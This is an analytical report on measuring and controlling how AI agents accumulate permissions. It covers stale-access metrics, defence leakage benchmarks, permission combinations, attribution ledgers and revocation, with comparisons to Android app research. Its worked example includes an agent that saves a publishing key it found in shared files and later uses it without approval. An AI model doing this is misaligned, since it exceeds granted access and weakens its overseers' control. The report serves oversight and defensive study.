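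Lₜ is the hardest set to fill in because nobody knows everything an ongoing job will need later. The company can therefore call a permission stale only provisionally, and may have to correct the figure if the agent needs that permission again.

Suppose that in July the company switches to booking rooms through an agency and finalizes its conference dates, so the agent no longer needs the payment card or the calendar permission. In August the agent gets an administrator login to work around a one-day failure of the registration site, and keeps the login afterwards. In September the office manager removes the card and the calendar permission.

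| End of month | Gained | Lost | Held | Stale permissions | Count | Weighted by type of action | Weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0 | 0 | 5 | Calendar, card | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| August | 1 | 0 | 6 | Calendar, card, login | 3 | 15 | 57 |
| September | 0 | 2 | 4 | Login | 1 | 9 | 27 |

The last two columns apply weights from two recent papers. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing permissions. On this scale, the calendar and the card each count as 3 and the login as 9.

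*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights actions by whether they are reversible and how far their effects reach. Reading the user's own data counts as 1, a reversible action that affects other people as 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user as 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money as 27. The calendar still counts as 3, but the card now counts as 27. The login also counts as 27, because an administrator could permanently delete attendees' registrations.

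Between July and September, stale access fell by half by the plain count, rose by half under the first set of weights, and fell by a tenth under the second. These differences come from judgements about what is dangerous, so more accurate records wouldn't resolve them. A company could make its figures harder to manipulate by setting the weights before it looks at the results, as Yu and colleagues did, and by always reporting the plain count as well.

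The monthly counts add up to 2 + 3 + 1, or six permission-months of stale access. This total reflects how long stale permissions stayed in place, which a single snapshot doesn't show. If the office manager had removed the calendar and the card in August, the September snapshot would be the same, but the total would be four.

Time since last use is easier to record than need, but it can be misleading. A rule that flagged any permission unused for 90 days would first flag the calendar, the least dangerous of the three permissions. The calendar was last used in March, so it would come up for review at the end of June, when the company might still have wanted to move a conference. The rule would flag the administrator login last, in November.

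### When weights change a real comparison

Sharma and colleagues developed their weights to test defences, the software that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. They took 97 office tasks from an existing benchmark, offered each defence thousands of actions that the tasks didn't need, and calculated

leakage = total weight of the unneeded actions it allowed ÷ total weight of all the unneeded actions offered.

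Sharma and colleagues tested Permission Assistant, a defence that predicts whether a user would approve an action, and CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from. When all unneeded actions counted equally, Permission Assistant allowed 20.7% of them and CaMeL allowed 11.0%. When more harmful actions counted for more, with weights from 1 to 27, the figures were 8.1% and 9.0%. CaMeL's clear lead disappeared, but the weighted difference is too small to show that Permission Assistant is better. The overall ranking of defences changed less than this under other weights, provided that more harmful actions always counted for more.

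Leakage can also be low because a defence blocks actions the agent needs. CaMeL let through only 70% of the actions that a typical task needed, compared with 96% for Permission Assistant, and a defence that blocked everything would have no leakage. Similarly, an agent with no permissions has no excess permissions, so a monthly record should also include how often the agent lacked access it needed.

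Claude Code's auto mode had a weighted leakage of 30%, not much better than the 36% for a simple list of the tools each task needs. Auto mode is meant to stop dangerous actions rather than all unnecessary ones, but the result suggests companies shouldn't use it as a substitute for removing permissions.

### Allow rules of different breadth

Weights work less well for allow rules, because two rules with the same purpose can cover very different numbers of actions. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the actions instead. They started with a set of actions for which an agent would normally have to ask permission. They then calculated what share of these the agent could take without asking after the user had approved its actions in a series of ordinary programming tasks.

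The result depended greatly on how each agent saves approvals. Goose saves an approval for a whole tool, and its share reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI saves an approval for a command such as "git", whatever follows it, and its share rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex saves the beginning of the command, and its share reached only 12% after 64 tasks. OpenCode saves the exact command, and its share reached only 11% after the same number.

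A Goose user with one saved rule might let the agent do more unattended than a Codex user with dozens, so counting rules could rank these agents in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a better measure of how much an agent can do unattended. However, they built up the saved approvals by replaying benchmark tasks, and a user who often approves an action just once would save fewer. The measure also doesn't separate useful actions from unnecessary ones.

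Few people test for accumulation across tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers work up to April 2026, found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

### When there is no single minimum

All of these calculations of excess assume that somebody can say which permissions a job needs. Sometimes there are several correct answers. Suppose an agent has to read the conference registrations, and the company's software offers two permissions that would allow it:

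- Permission 1 lets the agent read and edit the registrations.
- Permission 2 lets it read the registrations, the contracts and the staff salaries, but not edit anything.

Permission 1 and permission 2 are each sufficient, and neither contains the other. Permission 1 is smaller by count because it includes one unneeded editing ability, while permission 2 includes two unneeded reading abilities. But if editing counts as 3 and reading as 1, permission 2 is smaller, with an excess of 2 rather than 3. An auditor who chose one permission as the standard could record excess for an agent that had the other, even if the agent couldn't give up any ability without gaining a different one.

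Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the tables that Microsoft and Google publish of which permissions allow which operations to check how often a task has more than one minimal set of permissions. A set is minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data in Microsoft's services, had two or more minimal sets, each allowing something the others did not. The figure for Google was 3.2%.

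One of Xu's examples is reading information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. An agent can use the BigQuery permission, which allows 286 operations in 10 services, or a read-only permission for Google's cloud, which allows 565 operations in 27 services. By Xu's count, 144 of the first group can change something, compared with 61 of the second. The BigQuery permission is narrower, but the other can do less damage. (Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request, which may be why a read-only permission appears to allow any.)

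Xu generated the tasks from the way the companies group their operations, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how many real jobs have this problem. But it is high enough that an auditor of Microsoft permissions should expect to encounter the problem.

An official severity scale can miss large differences in how much access permissions give. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. To list and create permission grants, an application can use either a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) or one that reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, so counting level-4 permissions would not distinguish them.

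The top rating may be sensible for both permissions, because either one allows an application to create further permission grants, which could open up far more than 11 endpoints. The number of endpoints is a poor measure of power when an application can use one of them to gain access to others.

Microsoft's scale also seems to be coarse in general, not just for these difficult cases. In the two main types of Graph access, it gave the same level to 67% and 74% of the pairs in which neither set contained the other, but also to 61% of pairs in which one set contained the other, where the correct order is clear.

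*Lost in Permissions* (2026) examined more than 8,000 third-party applications for Microsoft 365 and found that many request access across a whole organisation, such as permission to read and change its entire directory. The study compared each application's permissions with its stated function, which is one way to estimate what access it needs without relying on which permissions it actually uses.

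Removing a permission and checking whether the job still works, as *Aletheia* does, can reveal excess access even when there is no single minimum set of permissions. This test doesn't show whether a narrower permission could replace a broader one, so the company should also list the alternatives and choose between them. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the access.

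Adding permissions one step at a time doesn't necessarily produce a larger set than planning ahead. In 23,448 invented Google workflows, an agent that chose the narrowest sufficient permission at each step ended with a minimal set for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. The size of the final set is reassuring, but the agent could still keep those permissions long after finishing the work.

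When Xu asked six leading models to pick the option that added the least access, they chose a minimal one in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. A benchmark that checked only whether the choice was minimal would score nearly all of those decisions as correct.

### How permissions combine

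Counts and weights both treat permissions separately, so they miss what two permissions allow together. Suppose the conference company has a second agent for bookkeeping. In September it can edit the office calendar and pay suppliers on an approved list. In October the company removes its calendar access and lets it edit the approved supplier list.

```
edit the supplier list ───┐
                          ├──> pay anyone ──> rent computing power
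pay listed suppliers ─────┘
```

Each October permission is fairly harmless on its own. An agent that can only edit the supplier list can't pay anyone, and an agent that can only pay listed suppliers can't add new ones. An agent with both permissions can add any business to the list and pay it.

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Edit calendar, pay listed suppliers | Edit supplier list, pay listed suppliers |
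| Count | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted by type of action | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted by harm | 30 | 30 |
| Abilities within reach | 2 | 4 |

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a method for calculating the last row. An analyst writes rules, each with one or more conditions and a result. The calculation starts with the permissions the agent has, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all met, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For October, the first round adds the ability to pay anyone, and the second adds the ability to rent computing power.

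*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) calls an ability emergent if the agent can reach it only through a rule with several conditions. Both abilities added in October meet this definition, so an analyst who followed each permission separately would miss them.

Spera also proves that two agents can reach a forbidden ability together even when neither can reach it alone. The proof uses the smallest possible example, in which a rule has two conditions and each agent meets one of them. Checking each agent separately therefore can't guarantee that the group is safe.

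Rules with several conditions seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public collections. This figure measures how often tools depend on each other, as when a booking needs both a price and a visa check, but not how often permissions combine into something dangerous.

Parisel's method could miss the bookkeeping example if the company split the permissions between two finance agents. Two sensitive resources in different parts of finance are only about 0.05 apart, well below the threshold of about 0.22 in Parisel's own example. Parisel's and Spera's methods would therefore work better together, the first to identify influence across departments and the second to identify dangerous combinations within them.

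Parkinson and colleagues suggest a simpler way to include combinations. They raise the cost of access as an agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, multiplying it by 1 ÷ (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination the agent already has. If the forbidden combination is private data, untrusted content and an outside channel, having one element multiplies the cost by 1.5, having two multiplies it by 3, and they refuse access to the third.

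Under this rule, the conference company would have had to refuse its first agent permission to send replies in February, because access to the mailbox already gave it the other two elements. Within a session, the rule also counts elements from access the agent has since lost, because the agent may retain what it read.

The calculated reach will be too low if a relevant rule is missing, and too high if it includes a combination of permissions that the model can't exploit. It is therefore most useful for comparing one month with the next under the same rules.

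### What a company can observe today

| Quantity | Can a company observe it? |
|---|---|
| Access granted | Mostly, by combining records from several systems |
| Gains and losses | Yes, if it keeps dated copies of those records |
| Access used | Partly, from the services that keep logs |
| Reachable access | Partly, because some credentials and delegated rights are hard to find |
| Access needed | No, it has to estimate this |
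| Combined reach | Only for the combinations covered by its rules |

Cloud computing tools already cover some of this. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the number of unused or excessive permissions. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* explains that the index compares the permissions granted with those used, so it is closer to a measure of unused access than of creep.

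Microsoft has since retired the product that calculated the index. In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025) gave the final date as 1 November 2025 and said that another Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud, would continue to support the index. Devicebase reports that Microsoft is now dropping the index from Defender for Cloud too. A company that used the index to track its agents from month to month would have to start again with a different measure, which is a good reason to save the underlying lists as well as the score.

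According to Microsoft, Defender for Cloud still compares assigned permissions with actual use across Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud services. Microsoft's *permissions management* says the tool can also map the paths an attacker could take to a particular resource, which is a limited form of combined reach. But these tools wouldn't give the conference company a complete list, because they cover cloud accounts but not its payment card or an allow rule saved on a laptop.

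Even a company that issues all its agents' credentials through one system can measure only the access that system issued. Parkinson and colleagues warn that tools may have their own credentials, and that the servers behind them may keep old ones. Yu and colleagues suggest looking for the remaining access by checking active tokens, delegated credentials, saved sessions and the current state of the systems that grant permission. The company should do this regularly, because it may be unable to reconstruct last month's access once a token has expired or someone has changed a setting.

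## Who or what caused each gain in access?

Dated copies of an agent's permissions can show when it gained one, but not why. Research on phone apps has the same limitation, because an app's manifest lists permissions without giving reasons. Researchers have mostly inferred the causes from patterns, and some of those inferences are weak.

### Platform changes and developers' mistakes

Wei and colleagues found that changes to Android itself explained less than 3% of the permission additions and deletions they counted. This small share is less surprising given that ordinary developers couldn't use most of the permissions Android added between 2009 and 2011, when the total grew from 103 to 165. The other additions remain unexplained. Wei and colleagues ask what the main cause was, but they answer with a list of the permissions that apps added most often, which doesn't show why developers added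 them.

In *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) considered why some apps gained permissions and soon lost them again. They think developers are unlikely to add and remove features that quickly, and infer that many were confused about which permissions their apps needed. They consider libraries an unlikely cause because libraries' use of permissions tends to stay constant or grow.

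Confusion probably explains some of these cases, but some of the reversals may reflect a change to a template in an app-building tool rather than separate decisions by developers. A developer can also try a library and then drop it. Taylor and Martinovic add that inexperienced developers seem to be worst affected, since 96.5% of the apps were free and 81% had fewer than 50,000 downloads. But free apps accounted for 95.4% of all additions, and the study doesn't report what share of all apps had so few downloads.

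Taylor and Martinovic cite an earlier finding that more than 4% of 34,000 free apps listed the same permission twice. This is better evidence of carelessness, because the duplicate gives an app no extra access. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), some developers also described being confused about the difference between overlapping permissions, such as precise and approximate location, and sometimes adding several to avoid crashes.

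Open-source projects keep better records, because each saved change (a commit) has an author, a date and usually a short message. In *Who Added that Permission to My App?*, Krutz, Munaiah and colleagues (2017) used these records to trace permission changes in 1,402 Android apps. Developers who had made a larger share of a project's commits were more likely to change its permissions. In 83 of the 139 cases (60%) where one developer reversed another's change, the developer who reversed it had made more of the project's commits.

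Krutz and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may be correcting mistakes, but 60% is only modestly above half. *Permission Issues in Open-source Android Apps*, which covers 574 apps, found that regular contributors introduced and fixed more permission problems simply because they made more changes. In the records, one person may also appear under several accounts, and two people may work on a change that only one of them submits. The messages Krutz and colleagues checked were too short to establish why anyone changed a permission. Even a good version history may therefore show who added a permission and when, but not why.

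### What advertising libraries contributed

A permission can also come with code that the app's developer didn't write. In *Longitudinal Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions*, Book, Pridgen and Wallach (2013) identified 68 advertising libraries in 114,000 free apps. They dated each version of a library by the earliest app that contained it, then searched its code for calls to functions that permissions protect. Their estimates for May 2011 broadly matched a separate collection of apps from that month.

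The number of permissions the average library could use rose steadily over about two and a half years. Much of the growth was in permissions that help identify a particular phone, so Book and colleagues conclude that most of it served to collect more data about users. Location was the main exception. Google removed the location code from AdMob, the most common library, which was in about 39% of the apps. One supplier's decision can therefore increase or reduce access in tens of thousands of apps.

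These results don't show how many permissions the apps gained because of advertising. A library runs with all the permissions of the app that contains it, and it can check which ones are available. The app's access grows only when the library requires a permission that the developer then has to add, not when it uses one the app already has. Book and colleagues studied the libraries' code without comparing it with the apps' manifests, so they couldn't tell these two cases apart.

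Third-party libraries seem both to make apps request new permissions and to use permissions that apps requested for other purposes. Some developers in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* found that libraries had made their apps request permissions they hadn't expected. For *SCOPE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 600 popular Chinese apps and recorded which code was responsible each time an app used sensitive data. One navigation app told users that it needed their location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, but an advertising library from ByteDance was also reading it. Of 873 explanations that apps gave for their permission requests, 246 (28%) were incomplete, particularly about third-party libraries, so users approved those requests without knowing all the purposes they would serve.

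Taylor and Martinovic suggest advertising may also explain why free apps were more likely than paid ones to add permissions. This is plausible, but they acknowledge they could not easily tell whether the app itself or one of its libraries used a permission. Free apps may also differ from paid ones in other ways, such as how often their developers update them.

App developers may also face consequences for a supplier's code. After Book and colleagues collected their sample, Google removed many apps from its store. About 41% of the apps containing a library called AirPush disappeared, compared with an average of 11.6% across libraries. Book and colleagues couldn't establish why particular apps disappeared, but suggest that badly behaved libraries may have contributed.

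### Data that apps share without a prompt

Akanji and colleagues traced responsibility more directly in the second half of their study, on custom permissions. An app that stores data can let other apps read it, and its developer can create a custom permission to control which ones can. If the developer doesn't choose a protection level, Android treats the permission as normal and grants it to any app that asks. Suppose one app has the user's permission to read contacts and keeps a copy behind such a custom permission. Another company's app can then read the copy without the user seeing a prompt.

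Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app's code read or changed data that the other had stored in this way. They traced the calls in four steps:

1. Search the second app's code for calls to other apps' data stores.
2. Work out which store each call addresses, and keep the call only if the address matches the first app's store.
3. Note the name of the class, or unit of code, that contains the call.
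4. Attribute the call to the app if the class name starts like the app's own name, or to a library if it starts like a known library's name.

Akanji and colleagues could trace a call in 273 of the pairs. The calls came only from third-party libraries in 126 pairs (46%), only from the app's own code in 10 (4%), and from both in 127 (47%). The source was unclear in the remaining 10. The researchers conclude that libraries account for most of the access. Libraries were involved in 93% of these pairs, but the apps' own code was involved in half, so it would be wrong to treat the developers as uninvolved.

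The method misses calls that an app assembles while running, code that the app loads later, and code written directly for the phone's processor. It can also miss calls when a developer has used a tool to rename classes. 307 is therefore a minimum. Renaming mostly moves library code into the unclear group, which would make the libraries' share too low. As a check, Akanji and colleagues used a second tool and found known libraries in 90% of the apps it could analyse. This confirms that libraries are common in these apps, but it doesn't show that the calls came from them.

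The researchers confirmed this access in all 39 pairs they could test. They built test apps that had no dangerous permissions, and the apps read the data every time. The data included contacts in 12 pairs, login credentials in eight and medical records in one.

People can still disagree about who caused the access even when a call is traced correctly. The library made the call, but one developer chose to include the library, and another left the data open to any app that requested it, which was Google's default. The user is the only party who clearly played no part in these decisions. Some of the sharing may have been deliberate, since 74 of the 307 pairs included an app from Google or a device manufacturer.

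### Tracing an agent's access

An agent can gain access from at least six sources:

- a user who grants a permission or saves an allow rule
- an administrator who assigns the agent a role
- the agent's developer, who adds a feature or changes a default
- a tool supplier whose update adds functions
- a person or another agent whose rights the agent inherits
- the model, which can ask for access or use its existing rights to get more

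Some methods used to study apps carry over to agents. The agent's runtime could label every tool call with the component that made it, as Akanji and colleagues did with classes. It could also record when one component acts through another. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) does this for Android by comparing the names of the calling code and the code it calls, which reveals when one company's library uses another's. The equivalent record for an agent would show, for example, that the main agent called a sub-agent, which then called a payment tool.

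The comparison fails when a model makes the call. In an app, a researcher can find the line of code that somebody wrote to make the call. A model composes the call from everything in its input, which may include the user's request, the developer's instructions, a skill and an email from a stranger. A log can show a call for access to the payroll without showing which of these texts led to it. A researcher could remove each text in turn and repeat the task, much as *Aletheia* does with permissions. The researcher would have to repeat each version many times, because a model may respond differently to the same input. A call may also depend on two texts together.

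### A ledger of nine gains

Suppose the conference company's agent has five permissions in June and 14 by December, including the original five. An attribution ledger records where each of the nine new permissions came from.

| Month | Permission gained | Who asked or acted | Who approved | Task that justified it | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Read shared files | Office manager | Administrator | Find speakers' contracts | Staff would have emailed the contracts |
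| July | Edit shared files | Nobody | Administrator | None | Reading alone would have been enough |
| August | Read registrations | Agent | Office manager | Count special meals | The manager would have exported a list |
| August | Publish to the website | Agent | Nobody | Correct a speaker's name | The web designer would have done it the next day |
| September | Delete email | Mail tool's supplier | Nobody | None | The old version would have kept working |
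| September | Browse the web | Agent's developer | Nobody | None | The agent could already download pages by running code |
| October | Approve expenses | Director | Director | File the director's own expenses | A narrower login would have been enough |
| November | Read bank statements | Agent | Bookkeeping agent | Check whether a sponsor had paid | The bookkeeping agent would have answered yes or no |
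| December | Post on social media | Agent | Office manager | Announce the programme | The manager would have granted it a week later |

The administrator gave the agent a ready-made role for shared files, and the role happened to include editing. In August the agent came across the website's publishing key in one of those files, saved it and used it a few days later. In October the director lent the agent a personal login, which also let the agent approve other people's expenses.

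The agent started four of the nine gains in access, more than anyone else. People at the company approved five of the nine, another agent approved one, and nobody approved the other three. A reader could use this ledger to argue that either the model or the staff is driving the growth in access, depending on whether they count who started each gain or who approved it.

Both counts are correct. The first is evidence about what the model tends to do, and the second shows where a person had a chance to refuse. The office manager had the authority to refuse when the agent requested permission to read the registrations, so the company can reasonably hold the manager responsible. But if the manager approves nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do, the agent's access depends mostly on what it requests. The company might then achieve more by changing the agent's instructions than by reminding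 the manager to be careful.

Nobody approved three of the permissions, so blaming an approver would not help prevent them. The company would instead have to keep keys out of shared files, hold back tool updates until someone has checked them, and review new features before they become active.

### What would have happened otherwise

The answer in the last column is different. If the agent had never asked for or taken any access, it would have gained three fewer permissions, not four, because the manager was about to let it post on social media anyway. It would also have gained three fewer if the office manager hadn't asked for access to the shared files, because it wouldn't have had permission to read or edit them and wouldn't have found the publishing key.

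The publishing key appears in both groups because the agent needed access to the files and also had to decide to use what it found. The two causes therefore account for five gains, not six. If a company reported the share of its agents' access that came from each cause, the shares could add up to more than 100%. Anthropic makes a related point in its February study, which describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

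This column is also the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe what didn't happen. The manager could write down the alternative when approving a request, before knowing how things turned out. A company that supplies agents to many customers could get better evidence by telling a random half of its agents to try the access they already have before asking for more, then comparing what access the two groups have after three months.

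A record of gains also leaves out refusals. A model that asked for four permissions and got them all would look the same as one that asked for 40 and got four. Measuring propensity requires the 36 refused requests as well. Even then, a request doesn't show that the model was seeking power, since confusion can produce the same request.

### Linking requests, sessions and agents

The company could fill in most of this ledger only if it recorded a stable identity for the agent, the links between its sessions, and the chain of delegation whenever the agent used someone else's rights.

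The publishing key shows why sessions need to be linked. The agent saved the key in one session and used it in another. Someone who saw only the second session would find a valid key and a corrected name, but no sign that the agent had gained any access.

Anthropic can link sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but says it has no reliable way to group requests into sessions for agents that other companies build on its models. It could therefore study those agents' individual tool calls but not how the calls fitted together over time. It also can't see whether a person later reviews an agent's work. As a result, a leading model developer can't produce a ledger for many of the agents that use its models. The companies that run the agents are better placed to do so, because they can number their own sessions and keep records of their own approvals. Anthropic calls for better methods that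 also protect privacy, which is difficult because a provider that linked every session could follow a customer's business for months.

In August, Anthropic introduced a way to retrieve full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on developers' own machines, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026). Hyrax points out that the transcripts can't confirm whether anyone properly granted the access that the agent used. They would help a company record in the ledger who asked for access and for what task, but the company might have to look elsewhere to find out who approved it.

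Outside services have even less information. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry reports that Claude's web activity carries labels such as "Claude-User", but that Anthropic doesn't publish fixed network addresses for it. A website could record an apparent visit from Claude, but it couldn't tell from the label whose agent it was or use the address to check that the label was genuine.

Delegation adds another gap, because when the conference agent reads the bank statements, the bank may see only the bookkeeping agent's credential. OAuth's Token Exchange extension, from 2020, lets a token name the party acting now and those that acted before it, so the bank could record that one agent was using another's rights. But this record shows who passed on a right, not why, and it misses cases where one agent simply gives another a password.

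### Which agent was it?

A ledger also requires the company to know which agent gained the access. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use an invented story set in 2030 to show how difficult this could become. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

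Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects each action to a responsible person or company, from thick identity, which separates AI agents from one another according to their goals. With thick identity, the law could penalise the right agent directly when no person was in a good position to prevent the harm.

To track access, the ledger probably needs only an administrative identity, such as an account number that stays with the agent for as long as it has the job. Thin identity would connect all nine gains to the conference company, which is useful to someone the agent has harmed but doesn't help the company work out what went wrong. Thick identity requires knowing a model's goals, which are hard to infer from its behaviour.

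Several of the difficulties that Arbel and colleagues list still matter for such a number, including gradual replacement. If the company switches to a new model in October, it is debatable whether it still has the same agent, but the permissions belong to the account and remain in force. The ledger should therefore continue, with the model's version noted beside each gain, because the new model may request different permissions.

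Copying is harder to handle. If the company copies the agent in January to run a second conference, the copy inherits 14 permissions at once. The original's ledger shows no change, even though two agents can now approve expenses. The company would need a total across all its agents as well as a ledger for each. Sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes also need an entry, or at least a reference to the agent that created them, because any credential they save may outlast them.

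Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs limited rights to use that certificate. This would make authorised actions much easier to trace. It would help less with tracing use of the publishing key in the ledger, because a website that requires only the key would accept it from any agent that found it.

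## Can access be taken back?

Suppose the conference company decides in January that its agent should no longer publish to the website. The office manager can remove the permission from the agent's account, but the agent still has the publishing key it saved in August. The web designer can change the key, but that won't take back anything visitors have already read. And if the agent has made every correction since the summer, the staff may want to restore its access within a week.

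Taking access back can therefore mean at least four things:

- removing a permission, so that the agent may no longer use it
- ending live credentials, such as keys, tokens and open sessions that still work
- undoing what the agent did with the access
- ending people's dependence on the access, so that the work gets done another way

A company can remove an agent's permission in minutes, but it often can't undo what the agent has already done with it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a saved result can survive after an agent loses access to its source. An agent that can no longer open a contract, for example, may still have the contents in its notes.

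Some legal effects can also outlast revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but that at common law the company can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. It cites an 1879 English case in which a trader who didn't know the agent's authority had ended could still hold the principal to the agent's purchases. Courts may not treat AI agents the same way, but a company whose agent has booked rooms at a hotel for months would be wise to tell the hotel when it cancels the agent's card.

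### Warning developers and forcing them

Google has tried several ways of reducing the permissions that apps hold. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a warning that Google began showing developers in August 2017, which they were free to ignore. Google compared each app with 150 to 200 others that had similar functions. If an app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of those others requested (3% from September 2018), its developer saw a message saying so and adding that users prefer apps that request fewer permissions.

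By February 2019, Google had issued warnings about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps, and 59% of those apps had removed at least one permission. However, 45% of about 12,000 apps with similarly unusual permissions also removed some, although their developers never saw a warning. The difference of 14 percentage points is a useful effect, but much smaller than 59%. Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020) reports the "nearly 60%" without this comparison.

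Even 14 points may be too high an estimate of the warnings' effect, because Google didn't assign the warnings at random. The unwarned developers were those who didn't receive Google's report on pre-launch tests, and developers who do receive it may maintain their apps more carefully.

Peddinti and colleagues found that developers removed only 5,725 of the 28,446 permissions they were warned about (20%). At most 5,725 apps, or 30% of those warned, can therefore have followed a warning, so many of the 59% that the researchers say "adhered" must have kept the permission in question. The warned apps also dropped 45,866 permissions that no warning had mentioned. The researchers suggest that a warning prompted some developers to review all their permissions. This is plausible because warned apps dropped an average of 2.7 permissions, compared with 1.7 for the similar unwarned apps. Warned developers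 gave up access to the phone's list of accounts in 65% of cases, but access to the camera in only 7%.

Google got a much larger response when it made removal compulsory. In October 2018 it announced limits on access to text messages and call logs. Developers had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form justifying them, and Google would remove their apps from its store if they did neither (Bankhead, 2019, *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*). Google also pointed developers to narrower alternatives, such as a function for verification messages that let an app get a login code without reading every text.

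*How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020) reports that the number of apps with access to this data fell by 98%, but doesn't give the underlying counts. Akanji and colleagues found that silent additions in the same permission groups fell by 80% between 2017 and 2020. This is weaker evidence of the policy's effect, because Android 9 moved the call-log permissions into their own group in 2018. An app that had only phone access could then no longer gain them silently, which alone would have reduced the number of silent additions.

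The policy also took away features that some users had come to depend on, and Google had to give back part of the access. XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* describes how Google rejected EasyJoin Pro, an app whose selling points included sending texts from another device. Google also rejected Tasker, an app for automating a phone, then added an exception for automation apps and approved it in January 2019.

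### Resetting permissions in unused apps

Android 11 introduced an automatic reset in 2020. If a user doesn't open an app for a few months, Android withdraws the permissions that required a prompt. Google's *App hibernation* says that reopening the app doesn't restore them, so the user has to approve them again.

*What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reports that Android reset the permissions of 8.5 million unused apps in 14 days. This presumably counts copies on individual phones, since Google Play had only a few million different apps. N-Marandi doesn't say how many unused apps there were in total or how often people granted the permissions again, so the figure shows that Android removed access on a large scale, but not what share of stale access it ended.

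The automatic reset also has gaps. Google began extending it to older phones in December 2021, but turned it on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). Apps can also ask the user to turn it off, which makes sense for an app that reports a child's location in the background.

The main limitation is that Android checks whether the app is in use, not whether each permission is. If someone opens a messaging app every day but last shared a location two years ago, the app keeps its location permission. The conference company's agent works every day, so a rule like this would never remove its right to edit the calendar. Google also counts an app as used when another app calls certain parts of it. Under a similar rule for agents, an otherwise idle agent could keep its access because other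 agents kept contacting it.

### One switch for photos and videos

Users can withdraw Android permissions, but often only a whole group at a time. Suppose someone lets an app see their photos, and an update then adds access to videos without asking. Akanji and colleagues found that Android 16 has a single "Photos and videos" switch in its settings, so the user can't revoke access to videos without also revoking access to photos. They call this a "one-way ratchet" because an update can add a single permission to a group, but the user can only remove the whole group. Most people who need the app to see their photos will probably leave the switch on.

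The conference company would face the same choice if its mail tool used one login for reading, sending and deleting messages. To stop the agent from deleting mail, the company would have to disconnect the mailbox.

In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, 57.9% of one group of end users said they had no idea how to remove permissions. Developers in the same study had several reasons for adding permissions but rarely had one for removing them. They also didn't want to experiment with an app that worked.

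### Why a revoked agent may keep going

An agent's work may be spread across several services, so its access can continue after its owner thinks it has ended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why three common signs that access has ended do not prove that it has. Suppose the conference agent asks a booking service to reserve 40 rooms overnight, and the service accepts the request. An hour later, the office manager cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that the program has closed. The booking service still makes the reservation because it no longer needs the token.

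Zhu and Wang propose a stricter procedure:

1. Retire the original authorisation, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Put a barrier at every service that could still carry out an action.
3. Account for every task, credential and message already in progress.
4. Report that the access has ended, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is insufficient.

They tested this with an action the agent had scheduled before the shutdown. The action went ahead in all three runs that used only cancellation or only the first step, and in none of the other four. These were small tests without an outside service, so they show that the logic works but not how often real services would support the procedure. If a service offers no way to block or check pending work, the procedure can't confirm that access has ended.

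An agent may also have two sources of access to the same resource. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking access across chains of agents, requires an agent to stay active if it still has another valid source of authority. This makes sense when two departments share an agent and only one withdraws, but it also means that revoking a grant may change nothing. If the administrator withdraws the conference agent's role for shared files but the agent still has the director's login, it may be able to open the same files.

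Delegation makes access harder to revoke. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem in systems where agents can pass on restricted credentials without contacting the original issuer. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. If a revocation came at a random moment, the old token would work for another two and a half minutes on average. However, the agent is delayed each time it has to renew its token.

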